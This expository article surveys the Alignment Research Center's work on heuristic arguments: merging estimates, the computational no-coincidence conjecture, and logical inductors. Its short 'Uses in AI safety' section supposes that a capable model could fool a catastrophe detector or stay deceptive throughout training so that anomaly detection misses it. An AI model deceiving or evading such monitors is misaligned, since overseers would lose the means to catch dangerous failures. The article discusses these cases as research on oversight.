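They did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest positive number among all but the latest, and others hold the largest number when one particular entry is left out. Such values are useful because, when the largest number is left out, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But they could not explain most of the trained network's other 11 neurons or control the errors in their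 approximations, so they had no estimate of its accuracy that could compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center says that achieving this would be a major research breakthrough.

The 432-parameter network is far smaller than the random networks on which cumulant propagation succeeded, which have 65,536 weights per layer. But training matters more here than size, because a small trained network may depend on a few precise relationships, whereas the many small influences in a wide random network average out. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structured part of a trained network's weights from the random part, but leave this to future work. They also don't know how to match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small.

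### Uses in AI safety

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such estimates to make dangerous failures of AI systems rarer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a scheme in which developers would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training can miss a failure that never appears among the samples, but a deductive estimate could account for it. The scheme also needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and ARC points out that a sufficiently capable model might fool that program. Even an accurate estimator would give a best guess about the failure rate rather than a proven bound.

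The second use, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is meant to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason. For example, a camera may show that a room is safe either because it is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. An explanation of why the camera normally shows a safe room would apply to the first case but not the second.

*ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay, objects that there is still no concrete algorithm for this, and no clear way to distinguish tampering from an honest response to a new situation. The detector would also find nothing unusual in a model that was deceptive throughout training, because deception would be part of the normal explanation. The essay also doubts that methods developed for formal tasks will carry over to models trained on real data, because such models contain many facts that have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama"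 often follows "Barack". Wu and colleagues also list inputs from real data, whose distribution has no formula, as an unsolved problem. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the centre's returning executive director, calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

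## Whether heuristic arguments can be made sound and complete

A proof system is *sound* if it proves only true statements and *complete* if it proves every true statement. No heuristic estimator can be sound in this sense, because a sensible estimate can still be wrong. A weaker kind of soundness would require an estimator to combine arguments sensibly and resist misleading ones, and a weaker kind of completeness would require every true regularity in mathematics to have a heuristic argument supporting it.

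### Merging two estimates

Suppose the points of a network are joined by one-way links, each with a weight. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues used the total weight of all such trips to show how an estimator might merge arguments. Even approximating this total is extremely difficult for large networks.

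With n points there are (n − 1)! round trips. The crudest estimate assumes that the links in a trip are like n links picked at random. If W is the average weight of a link, this estimate is

$$S_0 = (n-1)!\; W^n.$$

A trip leaves every point exactly once, so a better estimate, $S_{\text{out}}$, replaces $W^n$ with the product, over all points, of the average weight of the links leaving each point. A trip also enters every point exactly once, so averaging over incoming links gives another estimate, $S_{\text{in}}$. The two estimates can be far apart, and they can have opposite signs if some weights are negative.

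Each of them corrects the crude estimate for a different fact. Accounting for outgoing links multiplies $S_0$ by $S_{\text{out}}/S_0$, and accounting for incoming links multiplies it by $S_{\text{in}}/S_0$. If all weights are positive and we presume that the two facts are independent, we can apply both corrections:

$$S_{\text{merged}} = S_0 \cdot \frac{S_{\text{out}}}{S_0} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_0} = \frac{S_{\text{in}}\,S_{\text{out}}}{S_0}.$$

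In an example with three points A, B and C, the four links that touch A have weight 2, and the two links between B and C have weight 1. Each of the two round trips has weight 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the true total is 8. The crude estimate is 2 × (10/6)³, or about 9.26. The outgoing and incoming estimates are both 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9. The merged estimate is 81/9.26, or about 8.75, which is closer to the true total than the other estimates. Merging two estimates of 9 gives a different number because the outgoing and incoming estimates correct for different things.

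Now suppose the link from A to B has weight 100 and the other five links have weight 1. The total is 100 + 1 = 101, and the outgoing and incoming estimates both equal it. The crude estimate is about 10,719, so the merged estimate is 101²/10,719, or about 0.95. This is too low by a factor of more than 100, even though both of the estimates being merged were correct.

The presumption of independence causes the error. If three links are drawn at random, each with probability proportional to its weight, most draws of three include the heavy link more than once, because it has 100 of the total weight of 105. Three links that include a repetition can't leave every point once or enter every point once. The crude estimate includes these repetitions, and the merged estimate corrects for them twice.

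Christiano and colleagues found the same failure in networks with *heavy-tailed* weights, where a few links have most of the total weight. The merged estimate was sometimes much worse than the crude one. Their repair treats the two facts as independent only among draws without repetition. In the example, this replaces $S_0$ in the formula with 101, which is twice the average product of three different links, so the merged estimate becomes 101²/101 = 101.

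The repair follows Tao's second rule, but a person had to notice the connection between the two facts, and the resulting formula works for one kind of problem. A general estimator would need a rule for merging any arguments that people submit.

### Valid arguments that mislead

As the earlier sum of decimal digits showed, a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and even a perfect merging rule would not prevent this. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with definitions too complicated for us to see which. The estimate of A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A is 1 raises it to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. This is bad luck, since learning A reduces the squared error from 3 to 2 when averaged over all eight combinations of values.

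That average doesn't help if someone chooses which proofs to present. For example, a sum might have 1,000 such terms, half of them 1 and half −1. Someone who has computed them all could submit proofs for only the 500 positive terms. The estimate would then rise to 500, although the sum is 0 and every proof is valid. An estimator could avoid this only by lowering its estimates for the other 500 terms. But a proof about one term is irrelevant to the others, so the six properties described earlier rule this out.

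Someone else can bring the estimate back to 0 by submitting the missing proofs. But if there are infinitely many terms, both sides may always have more proofs to submit, and the estimate may never settle. Christiano and colleagues report examples in which selected arguments prevent an estimator from reaching a reasonable value in any finite time.

Christiano and colleagues (2024) leave open whether an estimator should return 500 in a case like this or detect the selection. They suggest *surprise accounting*, which penalises long arguments much as the earlier score for explanations does. The penalty would help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop the estimator from being misled.

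### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper's guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, even though it can't avoid all of them. If it expects to raise an estimate after reading the next argument, it should raise the estimate now. Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition on their expected future prices.

Write $\tilde{E}(Y, \Pi)$ for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The condition of *iterated estimation* is that for every smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

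$$\tilde{E}\bigl(\tilde{E}(Y, \Pi),\, \Pi'\bigr) = \tilde{E}(Y, \Pi').$$

In the earlier example about the sum of twenty decimal digits, the estimate was 90.5 after a proof of the first digit, and a proof of the second digit then lowered it to 90. Given only the first proof, the expected value of the next estimate should be 90.5, because there is no reason to think that the second digit will be low.

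A stronger condition, *error orthogonality*, concerns predictions based on other estimates. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in Π,

$$\tilde{E}\bigl((Y - \tilde{E}(Y, \Pi)) \cdot \tilde{E}(X, \Pi_1),\; \Pi_2\bigr) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error left in the estimate of Y after the estimator has used every argument in Π. The second is its estimate of another quantity, X, from some of those arguments. If the estimate of their product were not 0, the estimator could expect to improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X. Kosoy's condition for optimal estimators has the same form but uses an average over random questions in place of the outer estimate.

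The condition requires $\Pi_2$ to lie within Π because new information can make old errors predictable. Let Y be the sum of the digits and X the first digit, let Π and $\Pi_1$ be empty, and let $\Pi_2$ contain the proof that the first digit is 5. The inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, but the outer estimator uses the proof to estimate Y at 90.5. It therefore estimates the product of the error in Y and the inner estimate of X as 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. This is acceptable because nobody could have predicted the error from Π alone.

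Both conditions are hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation without improving its other estimates, by detecting when it is asked to estimate its own estimate and returning the value the equation requires. The conditions also give a designer little guidance, because even their simplest cases involve the estimator's own program. They don't determine what the estimator should return for an ordinary sum.

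### Accuracy over many problems

The 2024 paper therefore tries replacing the outer estimate with an actual average. Choose a probability distribution D over problems. Let f(Y) be an estimate of the answer Y, and let X be any number one can calculate from the problem. The estimate is *X-accurate* if

$$E_{Y\sim D}\bigl[(Y - f(Y))\,X\bigr] = 0.$$

If X is always 1, X-accuracy means that f is right on average. If X is f(Y), f is *self-accurate*, and multiplying it by a constant can't improve it. For example, suppose that every problem is to add 2a and 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The estimate 3b is right on average and self-accurate. It is not a-accurate, because its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2, not 0. Adding 2a to the estimate would improve it.

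*Linear regression*, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, can merge estimates into one that is self-accurate and accurate with respect to each of the original estimates. But regression requires the right weights, and Christiano and colleagues had difficulty with two problems.

One is to find the average product of n quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution with mean 0. This average is a sum over all ways of dividing the quantities into pairs, in which each division contributes the product of its covariances. For four quantities,

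$$E[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4] = C_{12}C_{34} + C_{13}C_{24} + C_{14}C_{23},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$. For 20 quantities there are about 655 million divisions. An argument can calculate part of the sum, and clever grouping lets it cover a great many divisions at once.

To merge two partial sums, one has to know how much they overlap. If the covariances are independent standard normal variables and each partial sum covers 100 divisions, k of which are shared, regression gives each sum the weight 100/(100 + k). The best merger therefore adds the sums when they share no divisions and averages them when they are identical.

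Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the overlap can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a task for which nobody knows a fast method. They convert a formula into two partial sums. One represents the ways of setting the variables and the other the ways of satisfying each clause, so the divisions the two sums share correspond to the solutions. They prove this only for mergers that are weighted sums, but conjecture that no efficient merger of any kind can be exactly accurate. Random sampling can estimate the overlap fast enough unless the partial sums are nearly redundant, for example if both are enormous and differ by a single division.

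The other problem is to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products. Three simple estimates resemble those for round trips. One uses the average of each row, another uses the average of each column, and the third uses the average of the whole table.

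For three-by-three tables of independent, normally distributed numbers, regression gives the row and column estimates of the permanent a weight of about 0.87 each and the whole-table estimate a weight of about −0.30. For a table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 because some rows and columns contain only zeros. The whole-table estimate is 6 × (1/9)³, or about 0.008. The merged estimate is therefore about −0.0025, although a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

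Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate merges them in the same way as for round trips. The result is never negative for tables without negative entries. But Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which this merger is right on average, and they found no natural estimator that is both accurate and never negative for such tables.

They also object that the choice of D is arbitrary, since a single mathematical question doesn't come with a distribution of similar ones. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two earlier conditions and that they have no satisfactory formal version of their principle. They describe an algorithm for Boolean circuits that has two of the six properties from 2022, linearity and respect for proofs, but an uninformative argument can change its estimates.

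### Whether every regularity has an argument

When the merged estimate failed for heavy-tailed networks, Christiano and colleagues found a connection they had overlooked. In their 2022 paper, they conjecture that misleadingly low estimates for true statements can always be corrected in a similar way. They call a sentence *heuristically implausible* if arguments can push its estimated probability arbitrarily close to 0 and no further arguments can bring it back up. They conjecture that there is a deductive estimator for which no true sentence is heuristically implausible.

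They call this property soundness because it means that if no argument can reduce the estimator's near-certainty, the estimator is right. It is also a claim about completeness, since it implies that whenever something wildly improbable is true, there is an argument that makes it less improbable. For example, suppose twin primes stopped appearing after some point. The usual argument gives this a probability of 0. The conjecture implies that there would then be an argument connecting the primality of x and x + 2, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

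This is demanding for general statements. If every whole number had a certain property, but the best arguments gave each one only a 99 percent chance of having it, the estimated probability that they all did would be 0. A higher estimate would require an argument that brings the chance very close to 1 for large numbers.

Some estimators would satisfy the conjecture for uninteresting reasons. One could give a probability above 0 to every sentence that has no disproof, as a logical inductor does in the limit. Another could always believe the longest argument, or treat a long run of confirmed cases as evidence for the general claim. A third could always reserve some probability for undiscovered reasons. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether the reasons actually exist, so they restrict the conjecture to estimators that avoid these shortcuts.

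A sharper version requires that arguments can always raise the probability of a true sentence φ above $\varepsilon\,2^{-|\varphi|}$, where |φ| is its length in bits and ε is a small constant. There are at most $2^k$ sentences of k bits, so a well-calibrated estimator should put hardly any true sentences below this level by chance. The Occam bounds for logical inductors have a similar form.

Full completeness would require that, for every true statement, some arguments make the estimator lastingly certain of it, meaning that it stays nearly certain whatever arguments come later. A self-referential sentence shows that this is impossible. Let G be equivalent to "no arguments make the estimator lastingly certain of G". If G is true, the estimator never becomes lastingly certain of it. If G is false, some arguments make the estimator lastingly certain of G, so it can't become lastingly certain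 of "not G", which is true.

The evidence for the conjecture comes from mathematical practice. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 100, 13 primes leave 3 and 11 leave 1. Nobody could explain this for decades. A heuristic argument suggests that the primes and their powers, taken together, should divide evenly between the two remainders. Since the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. Mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

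Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities now have adequate explanations of this kind. They expect that thoroughly investigating an unexplained one would usually produce an explanation within months or years. They are reporting an impression rather than a count, and without a formal estimator they have to rely on mathematicians' sense of what counts as an explanation.

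Some researchers expect heuristic arguments to support many more true statements than proofs can. Let f be a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern or bias. For every N above 100, it is almost certain that more than 1 percent of the first N values are 1. A proof would have to use some structure in f. If f has none, the statement is true but unprovable, yet the heuristic argument for it takes one line.

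Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of a strong theory such as ZFC. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. One could reply that the axioms describe an orderly way of building larger and larger sets, which is a reason to expect them to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues think nobody can judge between these arguments without a definite estimator.

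### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason is too informal to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a precise version for *reversible* circuits, whose gates are all one-to-one, so different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which takes C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

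1. For every C with property P, there is a π that makes V accept and whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice plays the part of a heuristic argument, and V checks whether it makes the property plausible.

To see why the property would be astonishing by chance, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all strings of 3n bits, as researchers conjecture for circuits with enough layers. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that does too. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

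$$\bigl(1 - 2^{-n}\bigr)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 20, about a million inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 1 in $10^{455{,}000}$. The centre's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits, too few to expect even one to have the property by chance.

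Some circuits do have the property, however. The circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a reasonably short string can describe.

Hilton, one of the centre's researchers, uses a similar comparison to decide which coincidences need an explanation. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility with a 1 percent chance of being true, there are about 1,000 such possibilities, and around ten should be true by chance. The principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than expected from this count.

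An earlier version concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 for every input. It failed because V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many random circuits with enough layers also give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising. Sampling doesn't help with property P, because even in a typical circuit only about one in $2^n$ of the relevant inputs would show that P fails.

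### Why 99 percent

V must accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only the last 2n bits matter, and $2^n$ of their settings end in n zeros. On average, one of these settings should give an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. Some circuits of this kind therefore have the property by luck, and V must accept them. The advice that the first n bits never change would then also make V accept similar circuits without the property.

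If V were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search problem has no solution, a short proof can show this. Any circuit that answers yes or no to an input x can be turned into a reversible circuit that copies x to its output and flips the last n bits exactly when the answer is no. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros only if the answer is yes. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when the answer is no for every x, so a perfect V could verify with short advice that a search problem has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is always possible. The conjecture avoids this consequence by letting V make mistakes on up to 1 percent of random circuits.

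### Arguments for and against the conjecture

The centre believes the conjecture mainly because of the intuition that something too unlikely to happen by chance must have an explanation in the circuit's structure. Neyman, a co-author of the 2022 paper, also reports experiments in which small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This is weak support, because a small circuit has little room for a complicated explanation.

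A proof seems unlikely. The centre thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by an extremely unlikely coincidence. Neyman argues that a refutation may still be possible, because it could show that every V misses some circuit without identifying one. Giving a short proof that a particular circuit has the property might not refute the conjecture, since that proof could itself serve as advice.

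*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker wording, in which the 99 percent refers only to random circuits that lack property P. Hilton says the centre would accept either wording. The post claims to prove that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This could make the conjecture easier to refute, because evidence against a stronger version would count against either the original or the extra assumption.

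*refuting NCP*, a set of sceptical notes, doubts that the principle holds in general. It expects the principle to hold for many "squishy systems", roughly those that can be compressed, but for "dumb reasons". The opening conjectures concern other families of circuits, and a later edit marks them as ones that "don't count", so the notes are better evidence of disagreement about the intuition than of a flaw in the reversible version.

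The centre considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. For example, some V might work by a method unrelated to structure, in which case the conjecture would be true but would support the centre's broader belief much less. Hilton also says the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had the property, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. If the conjecture proved false for a deeper reason, the centre might lose faith that trained neural networks have the kind of explanations it seeks, and change its research direction.

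### Finding the explanation

The conjecture is only that suitable advice exists, and finding it may be much harder. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that no fast observer can learn anything from the new code beyond what the program outputs for each input. A rewritten circuit could still have short advice, consisting of the original circuit, its explanation and a record of the rewriting, but someone with only the rewritten circuit would have no practical way to recover that advice. If a neural network's structure were hidden this well in its weights, analysing the weights would be hopeless.

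A more recent overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, written as one researcher's own view, proposes avoiding this problem by watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. It also suggests that the advice might be short programs that generate the network. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without human examples. But rerunning the training takes a long time, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster. The overview describes these ideas as half-baked.

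The overview is also relevant to the critical essay's objection about facts that have no deeper explanation. It agrees that some facts about the world have to be measured, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so it would let an estimator use samples to learn about the data but not about the network. Training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. This separates the two kinds of fact in principle, but leaves open how to analyse a network that has stored millions of arbitrary facts in its weights. The centre has spent little time on real data so far.

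According to the overview, David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* predates much of what ARC now considers central, including the comparison of estimators with sampling. Work on that comparison has produced results for random networks, but the step from structure to advice remains undeveloped. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, according to the overview, which describes good examples in simple models of computation as a potential major success and continued failure to find them as "a huge red flag".

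## How a logical inductor could use heuristic arguments

Christiano and colleagues claim that a logical inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture if someone pointed out the heuristic argument for it. They also claim that the inductor would eventually learn to rely on such arguments once they have predicted well. They prove neither claim, and the theorems about logical inductors support both only with qualifications.

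### Showing an argument to an inductor

The first part is true of LIA, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, because LIA receives only theorems from the deductive process, not arguments. Some steps of the twin prime argument are theorems, such as the prime number theorem, and the deductive process eventually lists them. It never lists the step that treats x and x + 2 as independent, because that step isn't a theorem. LIA's list of traders already includes programs that apply the argument, and each joins on a fixed day, whether or not any mathematician has thought of the argument by then.

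A theorem about an estimator would only partly get around this. Suppose a heuristic estimator returns 0.73 for some sentence when given a certain argument. This is a fact about a computation, so Peano arithmetic can prove it and the deductive process can output it. But that theorem doesn't rule out the worlds in which the sentence is false. The sentence's price moves only if some trader buys or sells in response.

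The logical induction criterion permits an immediate reaction but doesn't require one. Changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so some inductors raise the price of the twin prime conjecture to 95 cents on the day someone publishes the argument.

### Twin primes in short intervals

The second part of the claim is about a record of predictions, so testing it requires a list of sentences. The following example doesn't come from either paper. For each n, let N be $2^{2^n}$, and let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "at least one pair of twin primes starts between N and N + (ln N)²". For n = 10, N has 309 digits and the interval contains about 504,000 numbers.

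Under plain independence, each number in the interval has a 1/(ln N)² chance of starting a pair, so the expected number of pairs is 1. Christiano and colleagues note that if different pairs are also treated as independent, the number of pairs in such an interval approximately follows a Poisson distribution, like the number of heads when 100 coins each have a 1 percent chance of landing heads. The chance of finding no pair is then $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, so $\phi_n$ has a probability of 63 percent. The known corrections for small primes raise the expected number to about 1.32, which lowers the chance of finding no pair to $e^{-1.32}$, or 27 percent, and raises the probability of $\phi_n$ to 73 percent.

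A program can write out $\phi_n$ quickly because the expression $2^{2^n}$ is short. Checking $\phi_n$ by testing every number in the interval takes time that grows exponentially with n, because there are roughly $4^n/2$ numbers with about $2^n$ binary digits each. The deductive process still settles every $\phi_n$ eventually.

Suppose only two traders, with equal weight, trade in these sentences. Trader A uses the corrected estimate and orders 10(0.73 − p) shares of $\phi_n$ when the price is p dollars. Trader B uses the plain independence estimate and orders 10(0.63 − p). Their orders cancel at 68 cents, where A buys half a share from B. If 73 percent of the sentences are true, A gains an average of 2.5 cents per trade and B loses the same amount. As the copies of B use up their budgets, the price rises towards 73 cents.

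The long wait for results limits how much either trader can trade. If A bought half a share every day, its budget could soon fail to cover its unsettled shares, and the budgeter would stop it permanently even though its estimate was right. A therefore has to keep few shares unsettled and have a budget large enough to survive bad luck. For instance, it could buy one share at a time at 63 cents and wait for each result. If the results behave like independent coin flips with a 73 percent chance of success, a copy of A with a $10 budget has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever exhausting it.

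The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies implies that the price of $\phi_n$ on day n tends to $1 - e^{-1.32\ldots}$, about 73 cents, if the sentences are pseudorandom with that frequency. Nobody has proved that they are. According to Christiano and colleagues, the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that the factor of 1.32 is correct for the density of twin primes as a whole. Even a proof of that conjecture might not be enough to show that the sentences are pseudorandom, because the intervals near $2^{2^n}$ contain a vanishing share of all numbers.

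The theorem can apply even when results arrive late. In its weaker version, the frequency needs to hold only under patient weightings, which put a limited total weight on the sentences whose results are pending. If the results aren't pseudorandom, the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback guarantees only that prices are right on average over widely spaced days, so individual prices may be far from 73 cents.

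The record also grows slowly. Suppose the deductive process settles $\phi_n$ on day $2^n$, which is optimistic for the standard process that lists theorems by length of proof. By day one million, it has settled 19 sentences. About 14 of these should be true if the corrected estimate is right and about 12 if plain independence is right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It takes roughly 100 results to tell the two estimates apart with any confidence, and the hundredth arrives on day $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Trader A might build up winnings sooner on other lists and use them to place larger orders here, but no theorem gives a date by which the price must be close to 73 cents.

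### Learning a number or learning an argument

A price of 73 cents doesn't show that the inductor has learned to use the heuristic argument. A trader with 0.73 hard-coded does as well as one that calculates the corrections for small primes, and a trader that counts how often the earlier sentences were true does as well in the long run.

The difference appears if the question changes every day. Let $\psi_n$ be the sentence "the interval near $2^{2^n}$ contains a prime x such that x + 2n is also prime". The corrections now depend on n. If n is a multiple of 3, for example, x and x + 2n leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is twice what it is for x and x + 2. Each odd prime q that divides n multiplies the expected number of pairs by (q − 1)/(q − 2). The estimate for $\psi_n$ is 93 percent if 3 is the only odd prime that divides n, 83 percent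 if 5 is the only one, and 97 percent if 3 and 5 are the only ones.

A fast program can calculate these estimates, because n itself is small enough to factor by trial division. If the results show no lasting bias relative to the estimates under patient weightings, then the price of $\psi_n$ on day n follows the estimates, by the theorem on varying frequencies. A trader that uses one fixed number would now lose money to traders that calculate the corrections. This is closer to learning to trust an argument, although a trader could also have found the formula by fitting it to past results.

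Bad heuristic arguments fail in the same way. For the sentence "this interval contains two primes that differ by 1", treating the primality of neighboring numbers as independent again gives a probability of 63 percent. Every such sentence is refutable, so the price of each day's sentence tends to zero, and traders that keep buying because of the 63 percent estimate lose their budgets.

Christiano and colleagues also consider what to do if twin primes stopped appearing after some point. They agree that nobody should keep betting on the usual frequency, because inductive evidence would eventually outweigh the heuristic argument. An inductor's prices for the interval sentences would then tend to zero, even if nobody had found a flaw in the argument. A purely deductive estimator would correct its answers for the intervals already checked, but would still return 73 percent for the next one until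 someone supplied a new argument.

### The twin prime conjecture itself

None of this determines the price of the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is a single sentence, so it has no frequency of truth, and traders can't build up a record on it. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it, its price settles somewhere between zero and a dollar, but the interval example doesn't determine where.

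If infinitely many of the sentences $\phi_n$ are true, so is the conjecture. Someone who accepts the 73 percent estimate and treats the intervals as independent will therefore give the conjecture a probability of 1. The inductor doesn't have to do the same, even if it assigns a good probability to every $\phi_n$. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, it is still false in some model with non-standard numbers, however many pairs the deductive process confirms, so the inductor can keep its probability below 1.

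A trader with a budget of $6 that treats the conjecture as certain could buy ten shares at 60 cents each. If no proof ever arrives, those shares are still worthless in some world that hasn't been ruled out, so the trader can never buy more without risking more than its budget. But on the interval sentences, each result frees money for the next bet.

Putting the conjecture on a list of open conjectures that an estimator considers nearly certain to be true doesn't help either. Provability induction doesn't constrain the price of any particular sentence, and it doesn't apply if infinitely many of the listed conjectures are true but unprovable.

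### Learning and estimating

Christiano and colleagues compare their position to an inductor's, because they have noticed a type of reasoning that often predicts well and want to formalize it. They also say that a neural network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it would have learned, and a description of its training wouldn't explain that. Logical induction is likewise a theory of how to learn, and a heuristic estimator would be one thing a reasoner could learn to use.

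An estimator should give a sensible answer as soon as it receives a good argument, even if it has no record of similar questions. Given the corrected argument, it should return about 73 percent for the interval near $2^{1024}$, whereas an inductor's price for the same sentence on day 10 could be anything. However, the estimator depends on people to find the argument, while LIA's list already contains every estimation method that a fast program can carry out.

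Because an estimator responds to each new argument at once, someone can mislead it by choosing which arguments to present. A debate between two sides doesn't solve this problem. In a simplified version of an example from Christiano and colleagues, each term of a sum is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so the average is zero. In each round, one side reveals a 2 and the other a −1, which raises the estimate by 1. After 100 rounds the estimate is 100, although there is no reason to think the whole sum is above zero. In the original example, the terms shrink so that the infinite sum almost surely converges, but the estimate still grows without limit.

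They conclude that a robust estimate requires beliefs about how someone selected the arguments, and that an estimator that makes no assumptions about selection can't have these beliefs. An inductor can acquire some of them, because a trader can make money by recognizing that a source is unreliable.

A deductive estimator is more useful than a logical inductor when someone wants a reason for a probability. The estimator's figure of 73 percent comes with an argument about how small primes affect the count, which a mathematician can examine. The inductor's price comes from balancing traders' orders, and it might be right only because one trader's program contains the right number.

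ARC's principle that an estimator should not predict its own errors can apply to a single quantity, but the inductor's guarantees about bias allow a large, obvious error on any one sentence.

### Using estimators as traders

Christiano and colleagues connect the two theories only loosely. They suggest that work on inductive reasoning may help clarify the standards for judging a heuristic estimator, but they don't regard a logical inductor as a good estimator itself. The combinations below are inferences from the published theorems, not published proposals.

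The most direct way to combine the two is to build a trader that uses a heuristic estimator. Each day, a program writes out a sentence and an argument about it, runs the estimator to get an estimate e, and orders 10(e − p) shares at price p, reducing the order when it has too many unsettled shares. If this takes polynomial time, the program is already on LIA's list of traders. A designer could move it to the top, because LIA works with any ordering of the traders.

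By the earlier bound, the copy of trader k with budget b can never be more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars ahead. For a copy with a $10 budget, this limit is about $3.2 billion if the estimator is 20th on the list and $6,144 if it is first. With a lower limit, the market can't keep offering the estimator profitable prices for as long. Moving the estimator up the list preserves all the guarantees of logical induction, because the list still contains the same traders.

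This arrangement also tolerates some of an estimator's faults. Cumulant propagation can give an event a probability of −3 percent, but as a trader it would just sell shares of that event at any price. The estimator that returns the midpoint of the proven bounds values each of the four products in the earlier example at 50 cents. If it bought one share of each at that price, it would pay $2 and later receive only $1.

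*steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a sceptic who spent about three months at ARC, criticises ARC's stated goal of a language that combines statistical arguments and logical chains in a seamless whole. A market combines statistical and logical knowledge in a less ambitious way. For example, $\phi_n$ implies that its interval contains a prime, so if a statistical trader pushed $\phi_n$ up to 73 cents while "the interval contains a prime" cost only 60, another trader could profit by buying the second and selling the first. Neither trader would need to understand the other's method. This doesn't answer the essay's criticism, because the market produces a price and not a combined argument.

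The trader's program also has to supply the arguments. One general argument covers all the interval sentences, but other problems may each need a new idea that no fast program can find. People could submit such ideas over time, and the deductive process could report them just as it could report data from a webcam. But the existence theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues assumes a computable deductive process, so it doesn't directly cover a market that depends on the ideas people submit.

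### Starting prices and the choice of arguments

An estimator could instead supply an inductor's starting prices. The inductor keeps all its guarantees if it uses the estimates as prices on only finitely many days. If it used them on infinitely many days, a trader might be able to exploit any lasting bias in them.

LIA prices any sentence that the trading firm doesn't trade that day at zero. The proof that the firm gains less than a dollar doesn't depend on this choice, so a designer could price those sentences at the estimator's figure instead, limited to between zero and one. But the first trader to buy a sentence regardless of its price could push it to a dollar in a single day. An estimator that trades has more lasting influence, because it keeps placing orders when the price moves away from its estimate.

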